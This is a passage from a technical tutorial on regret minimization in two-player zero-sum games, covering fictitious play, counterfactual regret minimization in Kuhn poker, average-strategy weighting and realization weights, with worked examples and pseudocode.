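By the same equation, a rule with a lower regret bound guarantees faster convergence. The main examples are optimistic rules, which guess the next payoffs as predictive RM+ does. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) recount in *Optimism Without Regularization* that some of these rules keep the sum of the two players' regrets below a constant in zero-sum games, so the gap of the average strategies falls in proportion to 1/T. Nguyen and colleagues note that no method that weights all iterations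 equally can improve on that rate in the worst case.

Farina also uses regret to prove von Neumann's minimax theorem, which guarantees that a zero-sum matrix game has a value. Player 1 uses any rule whose average regret goes to zero, while player 2 sees each strategy and plays a best response to it. Let P be player 1's average payoff. Player 2 gave the best reply in every round, so no fixed strategy could have held player 1's average payoff below P. The average σ̄₁ therefore guarantees player 1 at least P. By the definition of regret, no strategy of player 1 earns more than P + R₁(T)/T against σ̄₂. The highest payoff player 1 can guarantee and the lowest payoff player 2 can hold them to therefore differ by at most R₁(T)/T. This bound goes to zero as T grows, so the two payoffs are equal.

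### Why the proof does not cover single iterations

The gap of the pair played at iteration t is

max over σ₁′ of u₁(σ₁′, σ₂ᵗ) + max over σ₂′ of u₂(σ₁ᵗ, σ₂′)

Each of these gaps has its own maximum, so their sum over all iterations compares each player with a best response that can change from round to round, whereas ordinary regret uses a single fixed strategy for the whole run. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, identify this sum as the players' combined dynamic regret.

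The best alternative that can change every round earns at least as much as the best fixed one, so dynamic regret is never smaller than ordinary regret. The gap of the average strategies is therefore at most the average of the individual gaps. If every individual pair is close to equilibrium, the average strategies are too, but the reverse does not follow. In the worked run, the four individual gaps average about 1.53 (6.125 in total), while the gap of the average strategies is 0.5625.

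Both players can have zero regret while every pair of strategies they play is as far from equilibrium as possible. In matching pennies, both players choose heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the players play the four combinations in turn: both heads, heads against tails, both tails, tails against heads. Each player wins twice and loses twice, and any fixed strategy would also have broken even, so both regrets are zero. Both average strategies are the equilibrium strategy of half heads and half tails. But in every round one player could have turned a loss into a win by switching, so every pair has a gap of 2, the largest possible in this game.

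Suppose player 2 draws one of the T iterations at random before each real game and plays the strategy from that iteration. If player 1 doesn't know which iteration was drawn, player 2 is in effect playing the average strategy, and the theorem limits player 1's expected advantage. If player 1 does know, they can respond to that particular strategy, and their expected advantage depends on the individual gaps, which the theorem doesn't limit.

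Cai and colleagues distinguish three guarantees about individual iterations. Last-iterate convergence means that the gap of the latest pair goes to zero. Random-iterate convergence means that the average of the individual gaps goes to zero, and best-iterate convergence means that the smallest gap so far goes to zero. Low ordinary regret implies none of them. In the matching pennies example, the smallest gap among the four pairs is 2. In the worked run, however, the first pair has a gap of 0.5 and is slightly closer to equilibrium than the averages after four rounds.

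The difference can persist in long runs, even with a good learning rule. Cai and colleagues study an optimistic version of Hedge that has constant summed regret. The gap of its average strategies falls like 1/T. But for any number of iterations T, they can construct a game with two actions per player in which the gaps of the individual iterations' strategies average at least a constant divided by log T. If the equilibrium in such a game uses both actions of each player, the smallest of these individual gaps shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/6).

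### Fictitious play

Long before RM, game theory had a method whose averages converge while play keeps switching between actions. George Brown proposed this method, now called fictitious play, in a 1949 RAND report and a 1951 paper. In each round, both players choose a single action that does best against how often the opponent has used each action so far. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's version updated the players' beliefs in a different order from the modern textbook version.

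Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the method works in every zero-sum matrix game. At any time, the row player's past frequencies guarantee the row player at least a certain payoff, and the column player's past frequencies limit the row player to at most another. The value of the game lies between these two payoffs, and Robinson showed that both converge to it. Their difference, which is the gap of the average strategies, therefore converges to zero.

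Her proof uses induction on the size of the matrix. If every row and every column is a best response at some point during a long stretch of play, the actions' total payoffs cannot drift far apart, because each can change by only a limited amount per round. Otherwise, some row or column is never a best response during the stretch, and play is the same as in a smaller game without it, where the result already holds. The argument covers both simultaneous and alternating choices, and Robinson remarked that the alternating version seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

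In the game worked above, fictitious play cannot reach an equilibrium in a single round, because it always chooses one action and the equilibrium requires both players to mix. Every pair of actions it plays has a gap of 2 or 3. If both players begin with their first action, the row player plays the first row for three rounds and then the second row for seven. The column player plays the first column once, the second column seven times and then the first column twice. After these ten rounds, each player has used the first action 30% of the time, and the gap of their average strategies is 0.5.

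Fictitious play is the same as always choosing the action with the largest total regret, because total regret ranks the actions in the same order as total payoff. An opponent who can predict that choice can keep the player's average regret from shrinking, as the example with two actions worth 0 and 1 showed. Lazarsfeld and colleagues explain that the averages still converge because Robinson's result implies that when both players follow the rule in a zero-sum game, the sum of their regrets grows more slowly than T. This is enough because the equation between gap and regret requires low regret only in the actual run, not against every possible opponent.

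Without a worst-case regret bound, however, convergence can be very slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap of the averages in fictitious play shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Wang (2025) refuted this in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* with a game of ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks only like T^(−1/3), even though no ties between best responses occur after the first round. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) constructed, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks like T^(−1/k), and they checked the proof by computer. Halving the gap takes about 16 times as many rounds when k is 4 (20 actions) and about 256 times as many when k is 8 (76 actions). RM needs about four times as many rounds to halve its bound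 in any matrix game.

The averages also may not settle on one equilibrium, even if the gap vanishes. Suppose the row player earns 1, 0 or 1/4 with the first row and 0, 1 or 1/4 with the second, depending on which of three columns the opponent picks. Playing the first row with probability between 1/4 and 3/4 guarantees 1/4, the value of the game. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that in games of this kind, if the row player starts with no record of past play, their frequencies of play approach the set of equilibrium strategies but never converge to any one of them, however the row player breaks ties.

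## From one decision to a whole game tree

A game tree becomes a matrix game if each row and column stands for a complete plan. RM would then keep one total per plan. That is practical in Kuhn poker, where the players have 27 and 64 plans, but no computer could store a total for each of the more than 10⁸⁶ plans in Leduc hold'em. RM's guarantee would also be useless there, because its bound on average regret would not fall below the payoff range until the player had completed as many iterations as there are plans.

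Hedge is an exception. A plan's total payoff is a sum of contributions from separate decisions, so the exponential weight Hedge gives the plan is a product, and an algorithm can add up the weights of all the plans without listing them. In *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*, Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022) show how to do this in time proportional to the size of the game tree. The method does not carry over to RM, because the positive part of a sum does not split up by decision. Farina, Lee and colleagues also note that CFR performs best in practice in most games, despite its weaker regret bound.

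### One copy of RM per information set

CFR (Zinkevich et al., 2007) runs a separate copy of RM at every information set, and each copy chooses only among the actions available there, so CFR doesn't need plans. In Kuhn poker, player 1 needs six copies, as *Learning in extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) illustrates. Player 2 also needs six, and the 12 copies store 24 totals. The probabilities from all of a player's copies together make up a behavioural strategy.

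Each copy needs a value for every action. In a tree, the value of checking a Queen depends on the opponent's card and on what both players do next. CFR uses the counterfactual value, which for action a at information set I is

v(I, a) = Σ over positions h in I of (opponents' reach of h) × (expected payoff from h after a)

The expected payoff assumes that both players follow their current strategies after a. The value of the information set itself, v(I), is the average of v(I, a) over the actions, weighted by the player's current probabilities. The counterfactual regret for an action is the difference:

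r(I, a) = v(I, a) − v(I)

The copy of RM at I adds this to a running total R(I, a) and plays in proportion to the positive totals, exactly as in a single decision. In their slightly different definition, Zinkevich and colleagues first divide by the total opponents' reach of I, which gives an expected payoff for a player who is already at I, and then multiply by that reach in the regret.

### The weight by opponents' reach

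Opponents' reach determines how likely each position within an information set is. It also gives less weight to iterations in which the decision rarely matters. If player 2 bets after a check only one time in a hundred, a wrong response to that bet reduces player 1's expected winnings very little, so the regret is correspondingly small.

The formula leaves out the player's own reach, as if the player had tried to get to I. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this keeps the updates from vanishing at information sets the player rarely visits. Suppose player 2 always bets after a check and always folds to a bet. Player 1 always bets the King, which earns 1, but would fold it after checking and facing a bet. Checking and then calling would earn 2. If the weight included player 1's own reach, the regret for calling would be zero in every iteration because player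 1 never gets there. Player 1 would keep planning to fold, so checking would still appear to lose 1.

If the weight uses only the opponents' reach, it is 1/3, because two deals, each with probability 1/6, give player 1 the King. Each iteration adds 1/3 × (2 − (−1)) = 1 to the regret for calling. Once player 1 plans to call, checking has a higher value than betting at the first decision.

Updates stop when the opponents' reach is zero. If player 2 never bets after a check, player 1's responses to such a bet don't change. This adds nothing to player 1's regret, because those responses have no effect on the payoff.

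### The first iteration in Kuhn poker

In the first iteration all totals are zero, so both players choose every action with probability 1/2. Suppose player 1 holds the Queen, has checked and faces a bet. Player 2 has the Jack or the King. Each deal has probability 1/6 and player 2 bets half the time, so the opponents' reach of each position is 1/12.

Calling wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, so its counterfactual value is 2/12 − 2/12 = 0. Folding loses 1 in both positions, so its value is −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6. Player 1 calls half the time and folds half the time, so the information set is worth −1/12. The regrets are +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, so player 1 always calls here in the next iteration.

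The value −1/12 is then used in the calculation for the previous decision. If player 1 checks the Queen, player 2 checks half the time, and the two possible showdowns cancel out. Player 2 bets the other half of the time, which contributes −1/12, so checking is worth 0 − 1/12 = −1/12. The table gives the results for all six of player 1's information sets. Since both actions have probability 1/2, the regret for checking or folding is always the negative of the one shown.

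| Decision | Value of check or fold | Value of bet or call | Value of information set | Regret for bet or call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, opening | −5/12 | −1/6 | −7/24 | +1/8 |
| Queen, opening | −1/12 | 1/6 | 1/24 | +1/8 |
| King, opening | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | +1/8 |
| Jack, facing a bet | −1/6 | −1/3 | −1/4 | −1/12 |
| Queen, facing a bet | −1/6 | 0 | −1/12 | +1/12 |
| King, facing a bet | −1/6 | 1/3 | 1/12 | +1/4 |

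In iteration 2, player 1 therefore bets every card. This is a sensible response to an opponent who folds half the time, even with the King, but no equilibrium strategy opens by betting the Queen. Player 1's own reach is zero at all three later decisions. The regret totals there still change, because after the first update player 2 bets every card when player 1 checks.

### One iteration as pseudocode

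A program can calculate all of these numbers in a single pass through the tree. It tracks the reach probabilities on the way down and returns expected payoffs on the way back up. In the pseudocode below, p1, p2 and pc are the factors of the reach probability that come from player 1, player 2 and chance. R is the table of regret totals, and all payoffs are player 1's.

```
ITERATE:
  for every information set I of either player:
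    s(I) = regret matching applied to the totals R(I, .)
  WALK(start of game, 1, 1, 1)

WALK(h, p1, p2, pc):
  if the game ends at h:
    return player 1's payoff at h
  if chance moves at h:
    return the sum over outcomes c of
      prob(c) * WALK(h then c, p1, p2, pc * prob(c))

  I = the information set that contains h
  for each action a at I:
    if player 1 moves:  u(a) = WALK(h then a, p1 * s(I,a), p2, pc)
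    if player 2 moves:  u(a) = WALK(h then a, p1, p2 * s(I,a), pc)
  u = the sum over a of s(I,a) * u(a)

  for each action a at I:
    if player 1 moves:  R(I,a) = R(I,a) + p2 * pc * (u(a) - u)
    if player 2 moves:  R(I,a) = R(I,a) - p1 * pc * (u(a) - u)

  UPDATE-AVERAGE(I, the mover's own reach, s(I))
  return u
```

Player 2's update has a minus sign because player 2's payoffs are the negatives of player 1's. The program fixes every s(I) before the walk begins, so the updates are simultaneous. UPDATE-AVERAGE maintains a second table, for the average strategy, and weights each iteration by the player's own reach.

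The walk visits one position at a time, so the regret at an information set is added up across the positions in it. When a player holding the Queen faces a bet from an opponent holding the Jack, calling earns 2 and the current mixture earns 0.5, so the regret for calling rises by 1/12 × (2 − 0.5) = 1/8. If the opponent holds the King, calling earns −2 and the mixture earns −1.5, so the regret falls by 1/12 × 0.5 = 1/24. The total is 1/12, as before.

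### Why low counterfactual regrets keep total regret low

RM keeps the regrets low at each information set, but the averaging proof needs a low total regret for the player. That regret compares the player with strategies that change many decisions at once, whereas a counterfactual regret concerns a change at one information set. Zinkevich and colleagues connect the two with the theorem on which CFR rests:

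R₁(T) ≤ Σ over I of R⁺(I)

The sum runs over player 1's information sets. R(I) is the largest of the totals R(I, a) after T iterations, and R⁺(I) is R(I) or zero, whichever is larger.

In the proof, let F(I) be the extra counterfactual value the player would have collected over all iterations by playing the best fixed strategy at I and every later decision. The successors of I after action a are the information sets where the player might move next. For example, the opening decision with a Queen has one successor after a check (holding the Queen and facing a bet) and none after a bet.

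A fixed alternative picks some action a at I and then some way of playing at the successors. Its gain in each iteration has two parts. The first comes from switching to a and then playing on as before, which is r(I, a). The second comes from playing differently later. Only the opponent and chance can move between a and the player's next turn, so multiplying the opponents' reach at I by the probabilities of those moves gives the opponents' reach at the successor. The second part is therefore a sum of gains at the successors, each already measured in counterfactual value. Adding up the iterations and choosing the best alternative gives

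F(I) = max over a of [R(I, a) + Σ over successors I′ after a of F(I′)]

This step needs perfect recall. A player who remembers playing a at I cannot confuse the positions that follow with positions reached in another way, so different actions lead to different successor information sets. The alternative strategy can then choose its play at each successor separately. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) uses the same fact to split one large maximization into many small ones. If the player could forget the action, a single information set might follow both a check and a bet, and the best play after one might be wrong after the other.

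No R(I, a) exceeds R(I). Replacing negative terms with zero and including the successors of every action can only make the right-hand side larger, so

F⁺(I) ≤ R⁺(I) + Σ over all successors I′ of F⁺(I′)

At a player's last decision there are no successors, so F⁺(I) equals R⁺(I). Substituting upwards from there turns each F⁺ into a sum of R⁺ over an information set and everything below it. Perfect recall is needed again here, to ensure that each information set enters the final sum only once. The parts of the tree below two different successors share no information sets because, as *Hierarchical Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2023) explains, the player remembers a different past in each.

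At the top of the tree, F is the player's total regret, which proves the theorem. If a player has several possible first decisions, such as one for each card, we can join them under an imaginary earlier decision that has only one action and adds no regret.

In *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games*, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2018) derive the recursion as an equality, whereas Zinkevich and colleagues have an inequality. They express perfect recall as the condition that the player's decision points form a tree. Their version also covers payoffs that are not linear in the probabilities at each decision, as long as the losses are convex.

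There is also an exact formula for the regret against any one fixed strategy σ′, which Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, use:

regret against σ′ = Σ over I of (own reach of I under σ′) × Σ over a of σ′(I, a) R(I, a)

We can prove this by replacing the player's actual strategies with σ′ one layer of decisions at a time, starting at the top. Switching at I changes the payoff by the local gain at I, multiplied by the probability that σ′ chooses all the player's actions leading to I. The theorem follows because this probability is at most 1 and no local gain exceeds R(I).

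The formula also shows how far the theorem's bound can exceed the true regret. In the first iteration of Kuhn poker, player 1 earned 1/8. Betting every card would have earned 1/2, the most possible against a uniform player 2, so player 1's regret is 3/8. The three opening decisions contribute 1/8 each. The later decisions contribute nothing because a player who always bets never reaches them. The bound still includes their positive regrets of 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, so it comes to 19/24, just over twice the true regret.

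### The bound for CFR

The values at one information set depend on what the player's other copies of RM do later in the tree, and those keep changing. This does not affect the guarantee, because RM's bound holds however the values are chosen. If Δ is the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs in the game, counterfactual values at an information set differ by at most Δ, since the opponents' reach is at most 1. Each R(I) is therefore at most Δ√(|A|T), where |A| is now the largest number of actions at any of the player's information sets. With |I| information sets, the theorem gives

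average regret ≤ Δ|I|√|A| / √T

For player 1 in Kuhn poker, Δ is 4, |I| is 6 and |A| is 2, so the bound is about 33.9/√T. Guaranteeing an average regret of at most 0.01 takes 11.52 million iterations. For a fixed target, the number of iterations grows with the square of the number of information sets, so the bound looks discouraging for a game with billions of them.

Much of this is slack from treating the opponents' reach as 1 everywhere. Zinkevich and colleagues tighten the bound for poker, where all bets are public. Information sets with the same betting so far differ only in the player's cards, and the probabilities of those cards add up to 1, so the bound needs to count only betting sequences, not hands. Player 1 in Kuhn poker acts after two sequences, no action yet and a check followed by a bet, so the bound falls to about 11.3/√T and the guarantee takes 1.28 million iterations. Adding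 cards still makes each iteration slower, because the walk has more positions to visit.

The decomposition works with any low-regret rule at the information sets, and a better local bound gives a better bound for the whole game. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) changes predictive RM+ so that the length of its vector of stored totals never falls. With this rule, the regret at every information set stays below a constant and the gap of the average strategies shrinks like 1/T. Sullins and Kash prove the same for versions that use the last values as the prediction for the next ones, with simultaneous or alternating updates.

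Both results require an equilibrium in which each player's own reach probability is positive at all of their information sets. Kuhn poker has such an equilibrium for every γ below 1, since player 1 then sometimes checks with each card. The constants can be large, though, because they depend on the smallest of these reach probabilities.

### The 2007 poker experiment

Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. That was far too many to solve at the time, so they solved an abstraction, a smaller game that keeps all the betting rules but treats similar hands as identical. In each of the four betting rounds, they sorted hands into equal groups by the expected square of the probability of winning. Squaring favours hands that could still become very strong. With ten groups per round, the abstraction had about 1.65 × 10¹²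 states and 57 million information sets, making it roughly 100 times larger than any that earlier methods had solved.

In each iteration, the program sampled the tree by drawing the two players' card groups at random and updating only the 6,378 information sets possible with that draw. The table shows the results for four abstractions, with exploitability in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A small bet is the fixed bet size of the first two rounds. A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale.

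| Groups per round | Exploitability within the abstraction | Hours | Iterations (millions) | States (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 33 | 100 | 6.45 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 75 | 200 | 27.7 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 261 | 750 | 276 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 326 (four processors) | 2,000 | 1,646 |

The largest run took two billion iterations and just under 14 days. After 200 million iterations, its exploitability was below 13, even though the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average. Across three of the abstractions, the number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to the number of information sets, whereas the general bound grows with the square of that number.

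These exploitability figures cover only opponents restricted to the same groups of hands. An opponent who distinguishes hands more finely could win more. Zinkevich and colleagues could not compute how much, so they tested the strategies in matches of the full game. The ten-group strategy beat the eight-, six- and five-group strategies by 6, 14 and 20 thousandths of a small bet per hand, and two strong earlier programs by 36 and 55. Eight years later, Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ to solve the same game without grouping any hands.

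## How the average strategy is built in a game tree

In a matrix game, the average strategy is the plain mean of the probabilities from all iterations. In a game tree, a strategy has separate probabilities at every information set, and the average at each one must weight the iterations by the player's own reach. For every action a at information set I, CFR adds up a numerator:

S(I, a) = Σₜ (own reach of I at iteration t) × σᵗ(I, a)

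Dividing by the sum of the numerators gives the average strategy:

σ̄(I, a) = S(I, a) / Σ_b S(I, b)

Zinkevich and colleagues define the average this way in their theorem linking low regret to equilibrium. The probabilities at I add up to 1 in every iteration, so the denominator is the player's own reach of I, summed over all iterations. If the player's strategy in an iteration never goes to I, that iteration adds nothing, whatever the strategy specifies at I. Some variants also multiply each term by a weight that depends on the iteration number.

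### Why a plain mean gives the wrong strategy

Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker holds the Queen. In one iteration, they check with probability 0.9 and always call if player 2 then bets. In another, they check with probability 0.1 and never call. Player 1's average probability of checking over the two iterations is 0.5.

The second decision's own reach is 0.9 in the first iteration and 0.1 in the second. The numerator is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 for calling and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for folding. The average strategy calls with probability 0.9, whereas a plain mean of 1 and 0 gives 0.5.

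The table shows the probability that player 1 chooses each line of play, assuming player 2 bets after a check.

| | Bet | Check, then call | Check, then fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First iteration | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second iteration | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mean of the two iterations | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Average strategy | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Plain mean at each decision | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the average weighted by player 1's own reach probability preserves how often player 1 checks and then calls. The plain mean overweights folding in the second iteration, where player 1 would rarely have reached that decision.

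The average strategy and the plain mean earn different payoffs. If player 2 bets every card after a check, player 1 breaks even on average by calling with the Queen and loses 1 chip by folding it. Over the two iterations, player 1 then loses an average of 0.05 chips per Queen dealt on the hands it checks. The average strategy also loses 0.05, but the plain mean loses 0.25. The proof that low regret leads to equilibrium requires the average to earn the same as the sequence of strategies against every opponent, so it doesn't apply to the plain mean.

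A sequential version of rock-paper-scissors shows that the error can last forever. Player 1 first decides whether to play rock and, if not, chooses between paper and scissors. Player 2 chooses without seeing either decision. Suppose the players repeatedly go through all nine combinations of moves, and whenever player 1 plays rock, their unused plan for the second decision is paper. Both players have zero regret after every nine rounds.

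The average strategy plays each move with probability 1/3. The plain mean, however, chooses paper with probability 2/3 at the second decision because it also counts the unused plans. Using the plain mean, the player chooses rock with probability 3/9, paper with 4/9 and scissors with 2/9 overall. An opponent who always plays scissors wins 1/9 per round on average against this strategy, however many rounds the mean covers.

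### Own reach for the average, opponents' reach for regrets

CFR weights regrets by the opponent's part of the reach probability and the average strategy by the player's own part. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) puts the two updates on adjacent lines of its pseudocode, so a programmer can easily swap the weights by mistake.

CFR calculates regrets as if the player had tried to reach the decision. The average strategy instead has to reproduce how often the player chose each line of play, against any future opponent, so the training opponent's behaviour should not influence it.

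Suppose that, in the Queen example, player 2 bets after a check only with the King in the first iteration, and with every card in the second. The opponents' reach of player 1's second decision is then 1/6 in the first iteration and 1/3 in the second. Weighting the average by these numbers would give calling a total weight of 1/6 and folding 1/3, so player 1 would call only one time in three. This result would change if player 2 bet differently, even if player 1's two strategies stayed the same.

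The opposite mistake is to weight regrets by the player's own reach probability, which stops the player from learning at decisions they currently avoid, as in the earlier example with the King. Using the full reach probability in both tables would make both errors.

### Realization weights

The proof for matrix games relied on payoff being linear in each player's probabilities. In a tree this fails, because one player's probabilities at successive decisions multiply each other. The remedy is to describe a strategy by these products instead. The realization weight of an action is

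x(I, a) = (own reach of I) × σ(I, a)

The weight of an action a is the product of the player's own probabilities up to and including a. In the first iteration of the Queen example, checking has weight 0.9, calling has 0.9 and folding has 0.

Realization weights cannot be negative. The weights of the actions at an information set must add up to the weight of the player's previous action, or to 1 if this is the player's first decision. For example, the weights for calling and folding with the Queen add up to the weight for checking with it. Perfect recall ensures that all the positions in an information set follow the same previous action by the player.

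The payoff is now

u₁ = Σ over end positions z of x₁(z) × x₂(z) × c(z) × u₁(z)

Here x₁(z) and x₂(z) are the weights of each player's last action before z (or 1 if the player has not acted), c(z) is the probability of the chance moves, and u₁(z) is player 1's payoff at z. Schmid writes the same sum as xᵀAy, where x and y list the two players' weights and the matrix A holds the payoffs multiplied by the chance probabilities. If one player's weights are fixed, the payoff is linear in the other's, as in a matrix game.

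Let x̄ be the mean of a player's realization weights over T iterations. Each iteration's weights add up correctly, so their mean does too. It therefore describes a valid strategy, and dividing each weight by the sum of the weights at its information set recovers the probabilities:

σ̄(I, a) = x̄(I, a) / Σ_b x̄(I, b)

The numerator S(I, a) is T times x̄(I, a), and the factor T cancels, so this is the formula CFR uses.

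Induction shows that this strategy has the weights x̄. At the player's first decisions, own reach is always 1, so own reach under the average strategy equals the mean of the iterations' own reaches. Suppose this equality holds at an information set I. The mean is the denominator above, so multiplying it by σ̄(I, a) gives x̄(I, a). This is also the own reach of every information set that the player reaches next after a, so the equality holds there and, by the same reasoning, at every later decision. *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý, 2019) uses this induction to show that the equality holds at every position.

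Linearity now gives, for every fixed strategy σ₂′ of player 2,

Σₜ u₁(σ₁ᵗ, σ₂′) = T × u₁(σ̄₁, σ₂′)

The same holds with the players exchanged. These are the equations used in the matrix-game proof, and the rest of that proof applies unchanged. With simultaneous updates, the gap of the average strategies is the sum of the players' regrets divided by T.

CFR's regret bound therefore also limits how far its average strategies can be from equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, the tighter bound for games with public betting limits player 1's average regret to at most 0.01 after 1.28 million iterations. The same bound applies to player 2, because each player acts after two betting sequences. The gap of the average strategies is therefore at most 0.02, and their exploitability is at most 0.01 chips per hand.

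### Kuhn's theorem

Kuhn proved the general result behind this construction in 1953. A player using a mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before the game and follows it to the end. Two strategies of a player are realization equivalent if they contribute equally to the probability of reaching each end position. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) gives this definition and states Kuhn's theorem that, with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a realization-equivalent behavioural strategy, and vice versa. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) explains that equivalent strategies produce the same distribution over end positions whatever strategies the other players use, and shows that the theorem can fail without perfect recall.

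Realization weights explain why the theorem holds. Under a mixed strategy, the weight of action a at I is the total probability of the plans that choose a and all the player's actions leading to I. The weights of the actions at I sum to the total probability of the plans that choose all the player's actions leading to I, so dividing them as before gives a behavioural strategy. To convert a behavioural strategy into a mixed one, Gibson sets each plan's probability to the product of the probabilities that the behavioural strategy gives to the plan's actions.

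In the Queen example, each plan consists of an opening action and a response to a bet. The first iteration uses "check, call" with probability 0.9 and "bet, call" with probability 0.1. The second uses "check, fold" with probability 0.1 and "bet, fold" with probability 0.9. Mixing the two iterations equally gives these probabilities:

| | Would call | Would fold |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 0.45 | 0.05 |
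| Bets | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Half of all plans include calling, so the plain mean is 0.5. But a player who faces a bet after checking must have drawn a plan from the first row. Nine tenths of those plans call, so the equivalent behavioural strategy calls with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The plans that bet at once don't affect this probability, because a player following them never checks.

### Drawing one iteration before the game

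A player can also use the mixture to play the average strategy without calculating it. Before the game, the player draws one of the T iterations at random and uses that iteration's strategy until the game ends. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) proves that this is equivalent to playing the average strategy, and that an opponent cannot tell from the play which method is being used.

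The own-reach weights arise automatically. All iterations are equally likely at the start, but those that tend to play towards an information set are more likely to be in use when the player gets there. The probability that the player is using iteration t, given that they have reached I, is

(own reach of I at iteration t) / Σₛ (own reach of I at iteration s)

In the Queen example, a player who has checked and now faces a bet is playing the first iteration's strategy with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. That strategy always calls and the other never does, so the player calls with probability 0.9.

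Drawing a new iteration at every decision produces the plain mean instead. The player would check with probability 0.5, draw again, and call with probability 0.5, and so would do both only a quarter of the time. Drawing again is correct only if the probabilities of the new draw depend on the actions the player has already taken. After checking with the Queen, the player would have to draw the first iteration with probability 0.9.

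The two players must also draw their iterations independently. If both used strategies from the same iteration, their expected payoff would equal their average payoff during the run, which can differ from the payoff of the two average strategies, as it did in the four-round matrix game.

A player who meets the same opponent repeatedly should secretly redraw the iteration before each game. If they kept one iteration for a whole session, the opponent could gradually identify its strategy and exploit it.

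This method requires keeping the strategies from every iteration. Steinberger notes that a solver that stores strategies in tables would have to keep one full table per iteration instead of a single running sum. He designed the method for a solver that compresses each iteration's strategy into a small neural network, which takes much less storage. *DREAM* (2020) describes the method as mathematically equivalent to sampling actions from the average strategy.

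The program can also use the stored iterations to compute the full average strategy at a single information set. For each iteration, it multiplies the player's own action probabilities along the path to that set to get own reach, then applies the usual formula. This takes more computation than drawing one iteration, but it gives the probabilities of all the actions, which are needed to measure exploitability exactly.

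### Keeping the average in a program

A standard CFR program keeps the numerators in a second table, S, alongside the regret totals. The tree walk described earlier passes UPDATE-AVERAGE the information set, the mover's own reach and the current strategy there. The function and the final calculation are short:

```
UPDATE-AVERAGE(I, own_reach, s):
  for each action a at I:
    S(I,a) = S(I,a) + own_reach * s(a)

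AVERAGE-STRATEGY(I):
  total = the sum over actions b of S(I,b)
  if total > 0:
    return S(I,a) / total for each action a
  otherwise:
    return the same probability for every action
```

The program can make this update before or after it explores the actions at I. Neller and Lanctot place it after the recursive calls in their pseudocode, but on entry to the information set in their Java program for Kuhn poker. Either order works if the program uses the current iteration's strategy, not the one computed from the updated regrets. The player's own reach must also be the value on arrival at I, before the program multiplies it by the probability of an action there.

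Neller and Lanctot's Java program recalculates the strategy every time it enters an information set. This is safe because the program draws one deal per iteration, so it visits each information set at most once. A walk over all six deals visits each information set twice, once for each card the opponent could hold. Recalculating on the second visit would use regrets changed by the first, so the player would act differently at positions the player cannot tell apart. The earlier pseudocode avoids this by fixing all the strategies before the walk begins.

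A full walk also calls UPDATE-AVERAGE twice per iteration for each information set in Kuhn poker. The player's own reach probability is the same at both positions in the set, so this doubles every numerator, and the factor of two cancels in the division.

When the opponent's reach of a position is zero, the player's regrets there don't change, but the average still needs an update if the player's own reach is positive. Skipping that update would give the iteration too little weight in the average. A program that updates both players in the same walk can safely skip a branch once both players' reach is zero, because no regret or average-strategy numerator below it can change.

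#### Information sets with zero own reach

In the second iteration of Kuhn poker, player 1 bets every card, so their own reach probability is zero at all three of their later decisions, where they have checked and player 2 has bet. After the first iteration's regret update, player 1's current strategy always calls with a King there. But the average strategy weights each iteration by player 1's own reach, so the second iteration doesn't change it at these decisions. It still folds the King half the time, as in the uniform first iteration, while an unweighted mean of the two iterations would fold it a quarter of the time.

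The plain mean is better at this decision, but the correct average still reproduces how player 1 played over the two iterations. Player 1 checked the King with probability 1/2 in the first iteration and never in the second, so the average strategy checks it with probability 1/4. If player 2 bets, the average strategy checks and folds the King with probability 1/8, which is the mean of the probabilities in the two iterations, 1/4 and 0. The guarantee covers the strategy as a whole and allows bad choices at decisions the player seldom reaches, since those choices reduce the player's expected payoff only slightly.

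If own reach is zero in every iteration, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Neller and Lanctot's program then returns equal probabilities. Any other probabilities would give the same payoff against every opponent, because the average strategy never reaches that information set. However, a player who got there by accident would have no useful guidance. A full run of CFR that starts from uniform strategies doesn't have this problem, since own reach is positive everywhere in the first iteration. The problem can occur if the program leaves the early iterations out of the average or visits only part of the tree.

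#### The cost of the second table

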